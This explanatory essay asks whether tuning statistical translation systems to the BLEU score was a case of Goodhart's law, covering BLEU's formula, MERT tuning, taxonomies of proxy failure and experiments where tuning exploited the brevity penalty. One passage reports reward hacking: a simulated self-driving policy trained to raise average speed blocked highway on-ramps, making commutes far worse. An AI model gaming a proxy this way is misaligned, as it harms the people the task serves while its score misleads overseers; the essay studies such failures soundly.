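# Was tuning statistical translation systems to BLEU a case of Goodhart's law?

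## BLEU and how translation systems were tuned to it

Statistical machine translation translates text using statistics from large collections of human translations. It led research on automatic translation for most of the 2000s and the first half of the 2010s. Researchers judged these systems mainly by BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 (papers often multiply it by 100) for how many short word sequences a system's output shares with human translations of the same text. From 2003 they also tuned the systems to BLEU. Each system had a few numbers that governed its choice of wording, and researchers set them to the values that gave the highest BLEU on a sample of text.

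Goodhart's law, in its popular form, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. On one view, this happened when researchers tuned translation systems to BLEU, and the score lost much of its worth as a measure of translation quality. On the other view, the researchers adjusted only a few parameters, which did no harm, and BLEU went on ranking systems much as human readers did. Which view is right depends on details of BLEU's formula and of the tuning procedure.

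### The score

Researchers at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002. Human evaluation is slow and expensive (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006, *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*), so researchers could not repeat it after every small change to a system. Once people have translated the test text, a program can compute BLEU as often as needed. These human translations are called references, and a test set often has several for each sentence.

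The unit of comparison is the n-gram, a sequence of n consecutive words, with punctuation marks counting as words. For each length from one to four, the program counts the n-grams in the system's output and checks how many of them also occur in a reference. The ratio is the precision for that length:

$$p_n = \frac{\text{matching } n\text{-grams in the output}}{\text{all } n\text{-grams in the output}}$$

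BLEU sums both counts over the whole test set before dividing. It also "clips" the matches, so an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference that contains it most often. Without clipping, a system could just repeat the word "the" and get perfect single-word precision.

Precision has another weakness. A system that printed only the few words it had most likely got right would do very well. The brevity penalty (BP) counters this by comparing the total length of the output, c, with the total length of the references, r, using for each sentence the reference closest in length to the output:

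$$BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

BLEU is the geometric mean of the four precisions times this penalty:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Callison-Burch and colleagues give an example from the 2005 evaluation run by NIST, the US standards institute. Four human translators had translated a sentence saying that a man named Orejuela seemed calm on his way to a plane bound for Miami. The machine's version was "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane ..." It lacks a verb after "will". Counting punctuation marks as words, it has 18 words, and its matches with the human translations are as follows.

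| n-gram length | In the output | Matching | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 15 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 17 | 10 | 0.588 |
| 3 | 16 | 5 | 0.313 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | 0.200 |

The three single words without a match are "when", "taken" and the second comma. Clipping excludes the second comma because no reference has more than one. Multiplying the four precisions gives 0.0306, and the fourth root is 0.418. The reference closest in length is also 18 words long, so the brevity penalty is 1 and the sentence's BLEU is 0.418, or 41.8 on the 0-to-100 scale.

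If the machine had printed only "to the American plane", all four precisions would have been perfect. But the output would have been 4 words long, compared with 18 for the reference, and the brevity penalty would have cut the score to about 0.03.

Because BLEU uses a geometric mean, some matches raise the score more than others. With the other counts unchanged, one more matching four-word sequence would raise the example's score from 0.418 to 0.450, while one more matching single word would raise it only to 0.425. If any of the four precisions is zero, the whole score is zero. This happens very often with single sentences, which is one reason to compute BLEU over a whole test set. Lengths are also totaled over the whole set, so a sentence that is too short is not penalized if others are long enough to compensate. The formula does not account for the order of the matching pieces, an omission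 that critics of BLEU later emphasized.

### The weights

The earliest statistical systems multiplied two probabilities. A translation model estimated how well a candidate translation corresponded to the source sentence, and a language model estimated how likely the candidate was as a sentence of the target language. In 2002 Franz Josef Och and Hermann Ney proposed a more flexible arrangement, the log-linear model. It let researchers scale the two parts differently and add others, as Chiang (2012), in *Hope and Fear for Discriminative Training of Statistical Translation Models*, recounts. A candidate translation e of a source sentence f gets the score

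$$\text{score}(e) = \sum_i w_i \, h_i(f, e)$$

Each feature $h_i$ is a number that describes the candidate, often the logarithm of a probability, and each weight $w_i$ sets how much that feature counts. If the only features are the logarithms of the two original models' probabilities and both weights are 1, the sum is the logarithm of the old product. The system searches for the candidate with the highest score and outputs it. The search is approximate because a sentence has too many possible translations to check them all.

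A standard system had about 20 features. Neubig and Watanabe (2016), in *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, describe the usual ones:

- phrase translation probabilities, which come from counting how often a phrase in one language lines up with a phrase in the other, in both directions;
- the language model, which scores each word of the candidate given the few words before it;
- reordering features, which depend on how far the system has moved phrases from their original order;
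- a word penalty, which is a count of the words in the candidate. The language model gives lower probabilities to longer sentences, and this feature compensates.

Researchers built a system in two steps, using separate data for each. They first estimated the component models from a large body of translated text, anywhere from hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of sentences. Then they chose the weights on a development set of around a thousand sentences, a step called tuning. The separation matters because the translation model in effect memorizes long phrases from its training text. Weights chosen on that same text would rely heavily on the memorized phrases, most of which would not appear in new text.

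### Minimum error rate training

Och and Ney at first chose the weights that made good translations as probable as possible under the model. But a system prints only its top candidate, so raising the probability of a good translation from 0.1 to 0.3 doesn't change the output if a worse one has a probability of 0.6. It seems more sensible to pick the weights whose printed output gets the best BLEU score. This is harder to do because BLEU changes only when the top candidate for some sentence changes. Plotted against a weight, it is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so the usual methods of following a slope uphill don't work.

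*Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced the method that got around this problem, known as MERT. MERT minimizes an error measure, usually 1 minus BLEU. It searches along one direction at a time, typically by varying a single weight, and calculates exactly where the error jumps.

A toy example shows how this works, using a French sentence from Neubig and Watanabe, "la délégation chinoise appuiera pleinement la présidence". The reference translation is "the chinese delegation will fully support the presidency", and the system has only two features, a translation model and a language model. The translation model's weight is fixed at 1, and the language model's weight, w, can vary. The feature values below are invented, but the BLEU scores are the actual scores for these candidates, counting the full stop as a word.

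| Candidate | Translation model | Language model | Score | Wins when | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the delegation of china will in full support the presidency | −2 | −8 | −2 − 8w | w < 0.5 | 0.27 |
| the chinese delegation will fully support the chair | −3 | −6 | −3 − 6w | 0.5 < w < 1.5 | 0.75 |
| the chinese delegation will support the chair | −6 | −4 | −6 − 4w | w > 1.5 | 0.38 |

Each candidate's score is a straight line in w. The top-scoring candidate changes only at 0.5, where the first and second lines cross, and at 1.5, where the second and third cross, so there are only three intervals to check. The middle interval gives the best BLEU, and any value inside it will do, such as the midpoint, 1.0. Below that interval the system outputs the clumsy literal translation, and above it the language model's higher scores for short sentences lead the system to choose a translation without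 "fully".

With a thousand sentences, each sentence contributes its own crossing points, and together they divide the line into many small intervals. Within each interval, the output for the whole development set stays the same. The program adds up the n-gram counts and lengths for each interval, computes BLEU from the totals, and picks the interval with the highest score. It then repeats this for the other weights until no change raises the score.

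This search can stop where no single move improves the score, even though better weights exist elsewhere, so implementations start it from several random points and keep the best result. The search also compares only a limited list of candidates for each sentence, the system's highest-scoring translations. If every candidate on the lists is too short, the search may overcorrect and settle on weights that favor very long output. To guard against this, the system translates the development set again with the new weights and adds the results to the old lists, repeating the process until no new candidates appear. Even so, Neubig and Watanabe note that separate runs on the same data often ended with noticeably different results.

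The tuning procedure works with nearly any metric that a program can compute from sentence-by-sentence counts, and researchers used BLEU because it was the metric the field cared about. Candidate translations that the system would not choose at any weight don't need to be evaluated, so even a slow metric is practical. *Minimum Error Rate Training and the Convex Hull Semiring* (2013) mentions work that found it feasible to ask people for judgments during the search.

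MERT quickly became the dominant method, though according to Chiang it is reliable only up to a few dozen features. For larger sets, researchers turned to MIRA (the Margin Infused Relaxed Algorithm), which adjusts the weights after each sentence or small batch so that candidates with higher BLEU outscore worse ones by a margin. Neubig and Watanabe counted the tuning methods used by entries to the Workshop on Machine Translation, an annual competition. MERT tuned 80 percent of the systems in 2011 and 63 percent in 2014, when MIRA tuned 27 percent. Among the systems that human judges ranked best for at least one language pair in 2014, half used MERT and half used MIRA. Switching from MERT to MIRA changed how researchers searched for weights, but they usually still tuned to BLEU or a sentence-level approximation of it.

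### What else the field used BLEU for

By the mid-2000s, according to Callison-Burch and colleagues, researchers tuned their systems to BLEU and also used it to decide whether each small change had helped. In conference papers, they routinely claimed better translation based on a higher BLEU score, without giving a single example. Workshops ranked competing systems by BLEU, often with no human evaluation to confirm the order.

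The NIST evaluations were more careful because they used human ratings as well as BLEU. These yearly campaigns, part of a US defense research program, compared systems that translated Chinese and Arabic into English. People rated the output from 1 to 5 for adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) and for fluency (how well the English reads). Seven Arabic–English entries from 2005 have both BLEU scores and human ratings. Six of them were fully automatic systems, all phrase-based and trained on the same parallel text, and most had weights that MERT had tuned to BLEU. So the campaign used BLEU to score systems that were mostly tuned to BLEU. In 2012, Chiang still described BLEU as both the usual target of tuning and the standard measure of translation quality.

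Researchers kept the development text, used to tune the weights, separate from the test text. This protected against overfitting, where weights work well on the sentences used for tuning but worse on new ones. But because BLEU scored both texts, the separation did not protect against weights that raised BLEU scores more than they improved the translations for readers.

Neural systems later replaced the statistical ones. They learn translation in a single large network, and the short list of features went out of use, along with the separate tuning step.

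## What Goodhart's law says, and what would count as a case of it

### Two statements of the law

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped estimate how much money people in Britain would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, so the Bank could expect to control the money supply with interest rates alone. That gave it an argument for dropping its direct limits on lending. The Bank dropped them in 1971, and over the next two years its preferred measure of money grew far faster than the relationship implied.

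Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of this to the policy change itself. Banks were now competing hard for deposits and offered such high interest that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and redepositing it. A narrower measure of money kept behaving as predicted. Goodhart noticed a similar pattern in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974. The relationships broke down, and the measure the central bank had chosen as its indicator almost always failed worst. He made the point in what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a 1975 conference paper, writing that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...".

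The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who used it in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities. One of her examples was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

Goodhart's claim is about a policymaker who relies on a relationship between two quantities to control one of them, whereas Strathern's is about whether a measure still measures what it is meant to measure. For BLEU, Goodhart's version would mean that systems with higher scores used to translate better, but that translations did not improve as expected when researchers raised the score directly. Strathern's version would mean that BLEU no longer separated good systems from bad ones.

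Either can be true without the other. If tuning adds three BLEU points to every system without making the translations any better for readers, BLEU still ranks the systems in the same order as before. If tuning does improve every system but brings them all to about the same level, BLEU may be little help in picking the best one.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the one they care about, as researchers used BLEU in place of translation quality. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways optimizing a proxy can spoil its relationship with the goal. Their examples come mostly from teaching and wind measurement, but each way has a plausible counterpart in translation.

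The regressional type comes from noise. Suppose a team tries fifty versions of its system and keeps the one with the highest BLEU. That version is probably one of the better ones, but it probably also matched the reference's wording partly by luck, for example by writing "presidency" where "chair" would have been just as good.

In the extremal type, optimization pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. In the earlier example about the Chinese delegation, the best candidate, which ended in "the chair" instead of "the presidency", had a BLEU score of 0.75. The scrambled output "fully support the presidency. the chinese delegation will" would also score 0.75. Giving scrambled sentences high scores does little harm while systems seldom produce them, but a program that searched all possible strings of words for high BLEU could find plenty. *Embedded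 Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behavior can change sharply with little or no warning.

Causal failure happens when someone changes something that used to correlate with quality. Suppose weak systems tend to leave words out, so their output is too short and the brevity penalty lowers their scores. A researcher can fix the length by changing the weight on the word penalty, the feature that counts words. The score goes up, but the added words may be "the" and "of" instead of the missing content. In an extreme case, a researcher could leave the system alone and rewrite the references to match its output. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this kind of manipulation to a teacher changing test scores.

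The adversarial type requires a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the possibly apocryphal story of officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the reward. If a funding agency ranked translation teams by BLEU, a team that mainly wanted to win might spend its time copying the references' conventions for dates and spelling. MERT is a search procedure with no aims of its own, so this type applies more to the researchers' conduct than to the tuning itself.

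The types often occur together. Still, it matters which of them is at work, because the regressional type is far milder than the others.

### How much a noisy score exaggerates

Suppose a system's score is its true quality plus random noise, both following a normal distribution and independent of each other. If a system scores p points above average, its expected quality, measured from the average in the same units, is

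$$E[\text{quality} \mid \text{score} = p] = \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(noise)}} \cdot p$$

If quality and noise have equal variance, the fraction is one half. A system 3 points above average on the proxy is then expected to be 1.5 points above average in quality, with the other 1.5 points due to noise. The expected quality advantage would be 2.25 points if the variance of quality were three times that of the noise, and 0.75 points if the variance of the noise were three times that of quality.

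So someone who picks the highest-scoring system can expect a better one than someone who picks at random, though not one as good as its score suggests. Under these assumptions, each extra point of score adds the same amount of expected quality, however high the score goes. With equal variances, that amount is half a point.

This is a reason to doubt that the regressional type belongs under Goodhart's law at all. A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that it doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that any definition that includes it becomes very broad. The arithmetic supports the objection. Goodhart's relationship between money and incomes broke down, but regressional inflation occurs even when the relationship between score and goal holds. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories don't match the original discussions. If regressional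 inflation were enough, every imperfect score used to choose between things would be a case of Goodhart's law, and we could classify BLEU as one without examining any translations.

### When a proxy breaks

Several recent papers try to specify when optimizing a proxy stops helping. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Which form occurs depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is very large. Very large gaps almost never occur if the gap follows a normal distribution, but they occur occasionally if the distribution has a heavy tail, and a hard enough search for high scores will find them.

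Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this to cases where the error depends on the goal. They model optimization as keeping only cases whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold without limit. They distinguish four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens to the expected goal | What happens to the correlation between proxy and goal |
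|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Rises to its maximum | Stays positive |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum | Fades to zero |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Not part of the definition |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Not part of the definition |

When the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the outcome is benign, even if the two depend on each other. The proxy becomes useless for telling the top scorers apart, but the top scorers keep getting better.

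The strong outcome appears in an example where the error has a heavy tail and large errors tend to occur when the value of the goal is low. Almost any extremely high score is then due to a huge error, and selecting harder for score makes the result worse. For one setting of the tail, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to about a quarter. A lighter tail makes the goal fall faster in this example, so the outcome depends on how the errors are related to the goal as well as on how often large errors occur.

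These results are hard to apply directly to BLEU because they describe what happens in the limit, and BLEU cannot go above 1. With a single reference per sentence, a score of 1 would almost always mean that the system had reproduced the human translation word for word, which readers would presumably like. If BLEU is a misleading measure of quality, it is misleading at lower scores, and the question is whether this happens in the range that tuning covers.

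*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a definition that is easier to use. It starts from some ordinary way of behaving, called the base policy. A measure is a proxy if it correlates with the true goal under that policy. "Reward hacking" occurs when optimizing the proxy produces worse results on the true goal than the base policy does. This excludes measures that never correlated with the goal, as well as results that are disappointing but no worse than the base policy's.

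One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars move among human drivers. The goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher average speed comes with shorter commutes. But a program trained only to raise average speed learned to block the highway on-ramps with its cars, so highway traffic flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Ordinary driving had a true reward of about −2,280 and the speed-maximizing policy about −57,400, where values closer to zero are better. When the researchers also penalized the program for departing from ordinary driving, training on the same proxy improved the true reward, to about −1,150 in the best version.

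They also prove a lower bound on how much the true goal improves. If r is the correlation between proxy and goal under the base policy, and both gains are in standard deviations, then

$$\text{gain in goal} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{gain in proxy} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\right)$$

where χ² measures how far the new behavior has moved from the old. Take a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 0.5. If the square root of χ² is 0.6, the goal must have improved by at least 0.175. If it is 1, the bound drops to −0.125 and no longer guarantees any improvement. A fairly good proxy is therefore safe to optimize as long as behavior stays close to what it was when the correlation held. For translation, the natural base is the same system with its weights set some other way, and much of the dispute about BLEU is over how far twenty or so weights can move a system from there.

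Laidlaw and colleagues cite an earlier definition of failure from Skalse and others (2022), under which a proxy is "unhackable" only if it equals the true goal up to scaling. BLEU would fail this test, as would nearly every measure in practical use. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the newer definition, which it describes as less strict, and proves that the reward functions it constructs are not hackable by that definition.

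### Three tests for BLEU

Three findings would each be evidence that tuning to BLEU was a case of Goodhart's law, though not equally strong evidence:

1. Quality falls while BLEU rises.
2. BLEU gains overstate quality gains.
3. BLEU stops ranking systems as people do.

The clearest evidence would be a fall in translation quality when a system is tuned to BLEU. To look for it, researchers need to tune a system to BLEU, set the same system's weights in some other way, and ask people which output is better. A few worse translations wouldn't be enough, since almost any change to a system makes some sentences worse. The amount of optimization also matters, because quality can rise at first and fall only later, as researchers have since found with learned reward models.

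To show that gains are overstated, one needs to know how much human ratings normally rise with BLEU. Suppose that among systems nobody tuned to BLEU, three extra points go with an extra 0.3 on a five-point adequacy scale. If tuning then adds three BLEU points but raises the adequacy rating by only 0.1, two thirds of the expected improvement in adequacy is missing. Noise alone should cause some inflation, so the size of the shortfall matters. Researchers can allow for BLEU gains that bring half the expected improvement, but BLEU has failed as a target if the gains bring none.

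The ranking test is closest to Strathern's wording, but it's easy to misread because selecting high scorers weakens a correlation even without tuning. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, points out that height and basketball skill are correlated, but that among the tallest people the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest. In the earlier example with equal variances, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 across all systems but only 0.38 among the top tenth by score. So if BLEU correlates less well with human judgments in a contest between similar, strong systems, the narrow range alone may explain it.

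Tuning to BLEU can also inflate scores without changing the ranking, if every system in a contest was tuned that way and gained about the same unearned amount. A contest that mixes systems tuned to BLEU with others that were not is more revealing, because the unearned points could lift a tuned system above a better one.

### What would not count

BLEU had flaws before anyone tuned to it. The scrambled sentence about the Chinese delegation would have scored the same in 2002, when BLEU was new and MERT did not exist. If BLEU gives misleading scores to two systems that nobody tuned to it, the formula is at fault, not the tuning. Tuning is to blame only if it makes systems gain more from such a flaw than they otherwise would, or makes the flaw matter more.

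Monetary economists faced the same problem of separating the two. A 1986 paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, describes work that compared measures of money across developed countries. In each country, the measure that policy targeted related to the economy differently from the other measures. The equivalent for translation is to compare BLEU with metrics that nobody tuned to, or tuned systems with untuned ones. A low correlation between BLEU and human judgment doesn't by itself show whether the correlation was already low before tuning began.

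Overfitting, which the separate test text guards against, is a different failure. Suppose tuning raises BLEU by three points on the development set but by only one point on new text. The two-point difference is overfitting. If people see no improvement in the translations of the new text despite the one-point gain, the metric has failed as well. A larger development set reduces overfitting but doesn't fix a metric that rewards the wrong things.

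Overfitting and Goodhart's law are harder to separate in theory than in practice. Manheim and Garrabrant count some errors from limited data as extremal Goodhart effects. If BLEU on the development set is treated as a noisy proxy for BLEU on new text, overfitting also follows the same arithmetic as regressional inflation. But the goal there is a higher BLEU score on new text, whereas the dispute over BLEU is about translation quality.

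Showing that another metric would have been a better target also doesn't establish a case of Goodhart's law. If tuning to BLEU improves a system's translations a little and tuning to some other metric improves them twice as much, researchers chose the wrong target, but BLEU may still have risen in step with quality and kept ranking systems correctly. BLEU could also have stopped tracking quality under tuning and still have been the best target available, if every alternative would have stopped sooner.

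## The case that tuning corrupted BLEU

The argument has three parts. First, BLEU can give the same score to translations of very different quality. Second, tuning exploited this in real systems. Third, researchers also optimized for BLEU by keeping whatever raised it, and they could change far more than the twenty weights that tuning adjusted.

No single paper makes the whole argument. Callison-Burch and colleagues, who supplied its first part, even list setting feature weights among the appropriate uses of BLEU, at least until someone proposes a better metric. The papers that supplied the main evidence don't mention Goodhart's law. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) do mention it in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, which compares the era of statistical translation with that of large language models. Just after describing how MERT trained systems directly on BLEU, they write in a footnote that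 any metric used for both training and testing "threatens to become a particularly egregious exemplar" of the law. The warning is general, and they don't test whether it came true for BLEU.

### Many translations, one score

Take the machine's sentence about Orejuela from the 2005 evaluation, and cut it wherever two neighboring words never occur together in a reference. This gives eight pieces, among them "he was", "to the American plane" and "to Miami, Florida." Every match of two or more words lies inside one of the pieces, so someone can shuffle the pieces without losing a match. In general, a sentence of k words with b matching two-word sequences has k − b pieces, and the number of possible orders is

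$$(k - b)!$$

Here k is 18 and b is 10, so there are 8! = 40,320 orders, and all of them score at least 0.418, the original's score. Some score higher because shuffling can create new matches. "Taken to Miami, Florida. when he was, to the American plane which will appeared calm" scores 0.530 because it happens to put "plane" next to "which", as one of the references does.

The number of orders grows very quickly for long sentences with few matches. Callison-Burch and colleagues calculated it for every sentence from the system with the second-highest BLEU score in that evaluation. Some sentences had more than 10^73 orders, which requires at least 55 pieces.

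Word choice can vary as well as word order. The words "when" and "taken" match nothing in the references, so any other unmatched words could replace them without changing the score (Callison-Burch and colleagues suggest "black" and "helicopters"). Leaving out a name lowers the score no more than leaving out "the". When there are several references, an output can combine pieces of different ones and contain both "carry" and "take" where the source has a single verb. Callison-Burch and colleagues conclude that a higher BLEU score does not guarantee a better translation. They also give two practical cases, one from the 2005 NIST evaluation and one involving the rule-based system Systran, in which BLEU badly underrated a system that people liked.

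One objection is that a translation system would rarely produce these orders. MERT chose only among the system's own highest-scoring candidates. A language model gives "Florida. when" and "will appeared" very low probabilities, so the shuffled versions of the Orejuela sentence would rarely be among those candidates. The number of possible orders also falls as translations improve. If 15 of the sentence's 17 two-word sequences had matched, there would be only 3! = 6 orders.

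This reply is mostly convincing as far as scrambled sentences go, but it doesn't cover subtler errors.

Language models of that period scored only a few words at a time. In *Syntax for Statistical Machine Translation*, a summer workshop report, Och, Gildea and colleagues (2004) attribute the obvious grammatical errors in statistical output to the fact that only local n-gram models and simple alignment models influenced whether a sentence was well formed. The candidate lists therefore contained many sentences that were plausible from word to word but not well formed as a whole. BLEU, too, matches at most four words at a time, so it was little help in weeding them out.

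But BLEU had these weaknesses from the start, so the case against tuning depends on whether tuned systems gained from them.

### What tuned systems gained from the brevity penalty

The best evidence comes from *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms* (2008), in which Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues describe three situations from their own work where BLEU gave questionable or absurd results. In each, they were comparing versions of the same system, which is what the IBM researchers had designed BLEU for.

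BLEU's brevity penalty lets overlong sentences make up for short ones. It was especially lenient in the version of BLEU that most researchers then used, because that version compared each sentence's length with that of the shortest reference.

In one case, Chiang and colleagues used MERT to tune three Arabic–English systems to BLEU, one on newswire, one on web text and one on a mixture of the two. They then translated a new mixed test set twice, first using the system tuned for each genre and then using the mixed-genre system for all of it. Lengths in the table are relative to the references.

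| Test text | Genre-specific systems: BLEU | Length | Mixed-genre system: BLEU | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire | 51.1 | 0.98 | 47.9 | 1.14 |
| Web | 16.8 | 0.95 | 16.3 | 0.87 |
| Both together | 30.4 | 0.96 | 31.5 | 0.97 |

The mixed-genre system had a lower BLEU score on each genre but a higher one on the two combined. Its translations were too long for newswire, where their words often matched the reference translations, and too short for web text, where they seldom did.

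A system can raise its overall BLEU score by producing longer output for easy texts and shorter output for hard ones, even if it does worse on each text. Suppose, as a simplified example, that an easy text and a hard text each have a 100-word reference, and only single-word matches count. System A produces 100 words for each text and matches 80 on the easy one and 40 on the hard one. System B produces 120 words for the easy text and matches 90, then produces 80 for the hard text and matches 34. B scores lower on both the easy text (0.75 against 0.80) and, after the brevity penalty, the hard text (0.33 against 0.40). But when the texts are scored together, each system has produced 200 words, the same as the combined references, so the brevity penalty applies to neither. B has 124 matches and A has 120, so B scores higher, 0.62 against 0.60.

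It's less clear that the mixed-genre system's translations were worse. Chiang and colleagues also scored the output with METEOR, which gives credit for synonyms and measures how much of the reference the output covers, and with two other metrics, GTM and MaxSim. The mixed-genre system scored higher on all three for the combined text, as it had on BLEU, and for newswire too. The experiment shows that BLEU can rank two systems one way on a whole test set and the opposite way on its parts, but without human ratings we can't tell which ranking was wrong.

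The same loophole made a significance test give contradictory results. The sign test replaces one system's sentences with another's, one at a time, and counts how often BLEU goes up. Chiang and colleagues applied it to two versions of a system that scored 29.6 and 29.3, and each version came out significantly better than the other. The first version's output was slightly too long overall, so a short sentence from the second could replace one of its sentences without penalty. The second version's output was too short, so substituting a longer sentence from the first reduced its existing length penalty.

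### Deleting words and sentences

The third situation bears most directly on tuning. Chiang and colleagues gave a Chinese–English system extra rules that let it skip source words, and MERT set the weight for those rules. They also built a version that could skip only whole sentences. The results on the test set were as follows.

| System | Source words deleted | BLEU | METEOR | GTM | MaxSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
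| No deletion | 0% | 39.3 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 45.6 |
| Word deletion | 7.7% | 40.1 | 57.9 | 41.9 | 45.0 |
| Sentence deletion | 8.6% | 39.1 | 57.2 | 41.3 | 44.0 |

Word deletion raised BLEU significantly, while METEOR and MaxSim fell. GTM also rose, so the other metrics gave mixed evidence that deletion did harm.

Some deletions are right, because Chinese has particles and measure words that often have no counterpart in English. Dropping a content word can also help if the system would have mistranslated it. In one example, the ordinary system turned part of the name Magsaysay into "wheat Georgia", and the system with deletion rules left that part out. But in another, the deletion system dropped both "urban construction" and "Qinghai" from a sentence about urban construction attracting foreign investment to Qinghai. The ordinary system had translated both. The number of matching n-grams rose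 at every length from one to four, so the higher score didn't come just from writing less.

The sentence-deletion system separated the good effects from the bad, because the model translated each sentence independently and dropping one couldn't improve the wording of another. The system dropped 8.6 percent of the source words this way, leaving readers with no translation of the deleted sentences, yet its BLEU score fell by only 0.2, which was not statistically significant.

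Chiang and colleagues proposed a small repair, which they called a strict brevity penalty. It counts each sentence's length only up to the length of its reference:

$$c_{\text{strict}} = \sum_i \min(c_i, r_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the length of the output for sentence i and $r_i$ is the length of its reference. Suppose two references have 20 words each, and a system writes 40 words for one sentence and none for the other. The ordinary penalty compares the 40 output words with the 40 reference words and leaves the score unchanged. The strict penalty counts only 20 of the output words and multiplies the score by about 0.37.

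With the strict penalty, the sentence-deletion system scored 34.5, compared with 36.9 without deletion, and the gain from word deletion shrank to an insignificant 0.2 points. The researchers then retuned the systems to the strict score. The word-deletion system now skipped 5.0 percent of the test words instead of 7.7 percent, and the sentence-deletion system skipped almost nothing. In the genre experiment, retuning made the genre-specific systems slightly better on newswire, on web text and on both together.

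The retuned deletion systems are the strongest evidence against tuning to BLEU. Their rules and component models stayed the same, but changing the tuning target changed how much text they deleted. Deleting sentences didn't raise the score, since BLEU on the development set was 37.7 with or without sentence deletion. But because the score didn't fall either, MERT could settle on weights that discarded a tenth of the text.

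Chiang and colleagues ran no human evaluation of these systems, and they say one is needed to settle whether BLEU treats deletion fairly. They conclude that part of the gain from word deletion is probably an artifact. If so, BLEU overstated an improvement, which is a weaker finding than translations getting worse.

They checked the strict score against human judgments, from a 2007 workshop, of systems translating into English. Its average rank correlation with the judgments was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for ordinary BLEU. They advise against making much of this, because an experimental metric that gave unlimited credit for spurious extra words did better still, at 0.79. They suspect that the sample had too few systems and suggest adding some deliberately bad ones with very short or very long output. These would help because a correlation study can reveal a loophole only if some of the systems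 in it use that loophole.

### Researchers as optimizers

Deletion rules were not part of the standard set of features. Somebody had to write them, tune a system with them and decide to keep them, and the decision looked right when judged by BLEU. Researchers spent years trying new rules, features and kinds of model and keeping the ones that raised BLEU. That process is harder to defend than the tuning of twenty weights, which arguably doesn't give a system much room to go wrong.

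*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers that compared the translation quality of at least two systems, all from the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020. BLEU appeared in 98.8 percent of them. In 74.3 percent, BLEU was used without any other metric or human evaluation, and in 2019 and 2020 that share was 82.1 percent.

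Marie and colleagues count 108 new metrics from the same decade, but 89 percent of them never appeared in a translation paper at these conferences other than the one proposing them. Researchers probably kept using BLEU partly to compare their results with older ones and partly because reviewers asked for it. One reviewer in 2017 was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported only METEOR. A 2026 thesis, *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, notes that virtually all translation papers used BLEU as their main metric until recently, and that BLEU still reliably detects poor translations and large improvements.

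Small BLEU improvements are less reliable, and most papers report small improvements. Marie and colleagues give an example from a 2020 Japanese–English translation competition. One system led another by 1.1 BLEU points, which most papers would treat as clear evidence of better translation. But human judges preferred the other system, which also scored higher on chrF, a metric that compares short sequences of characters.

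The survey probably overstates the problem for the statistical era. It starts in 2010, and papers from its early years more often supplemented BLEU with METEOR or with TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference. Relying on BLEU alone became most common after neural systems had taken over and MERT had gone out of general use. The survey also covers only published work, so it misses the ideas that researchers dropped because of their BLEU scores, and selection by BLEU would have done much of its damage there.

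### Ideas that didn't raise BLEU

Researchers had tried adding grammatical structure to statistical systems, as well as components that work out which sense of an ambiguous word is meant, but BLEU scores didn't improve. Callison-Burch and colleagues thought this work might deserve a second look, with human judges checking for the specific improvement each addition was meant to produce.

One of these projects did include such a check. In *Syntax-based Language Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, Charniak, Knight and Yamada (2003) built a language model that used sentence structure and translated 347 Chinese sentences with it. They sorted the translations by whether the meaning and the grammar were right. The new system preserved the meaning as often as an earlier one by Yamada and Knight, but it produced 45 percent more translations that were right in both meaning and grammar. The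 BLEU scores did not reflect this gain and would not, on their own, have justified continuing the work.

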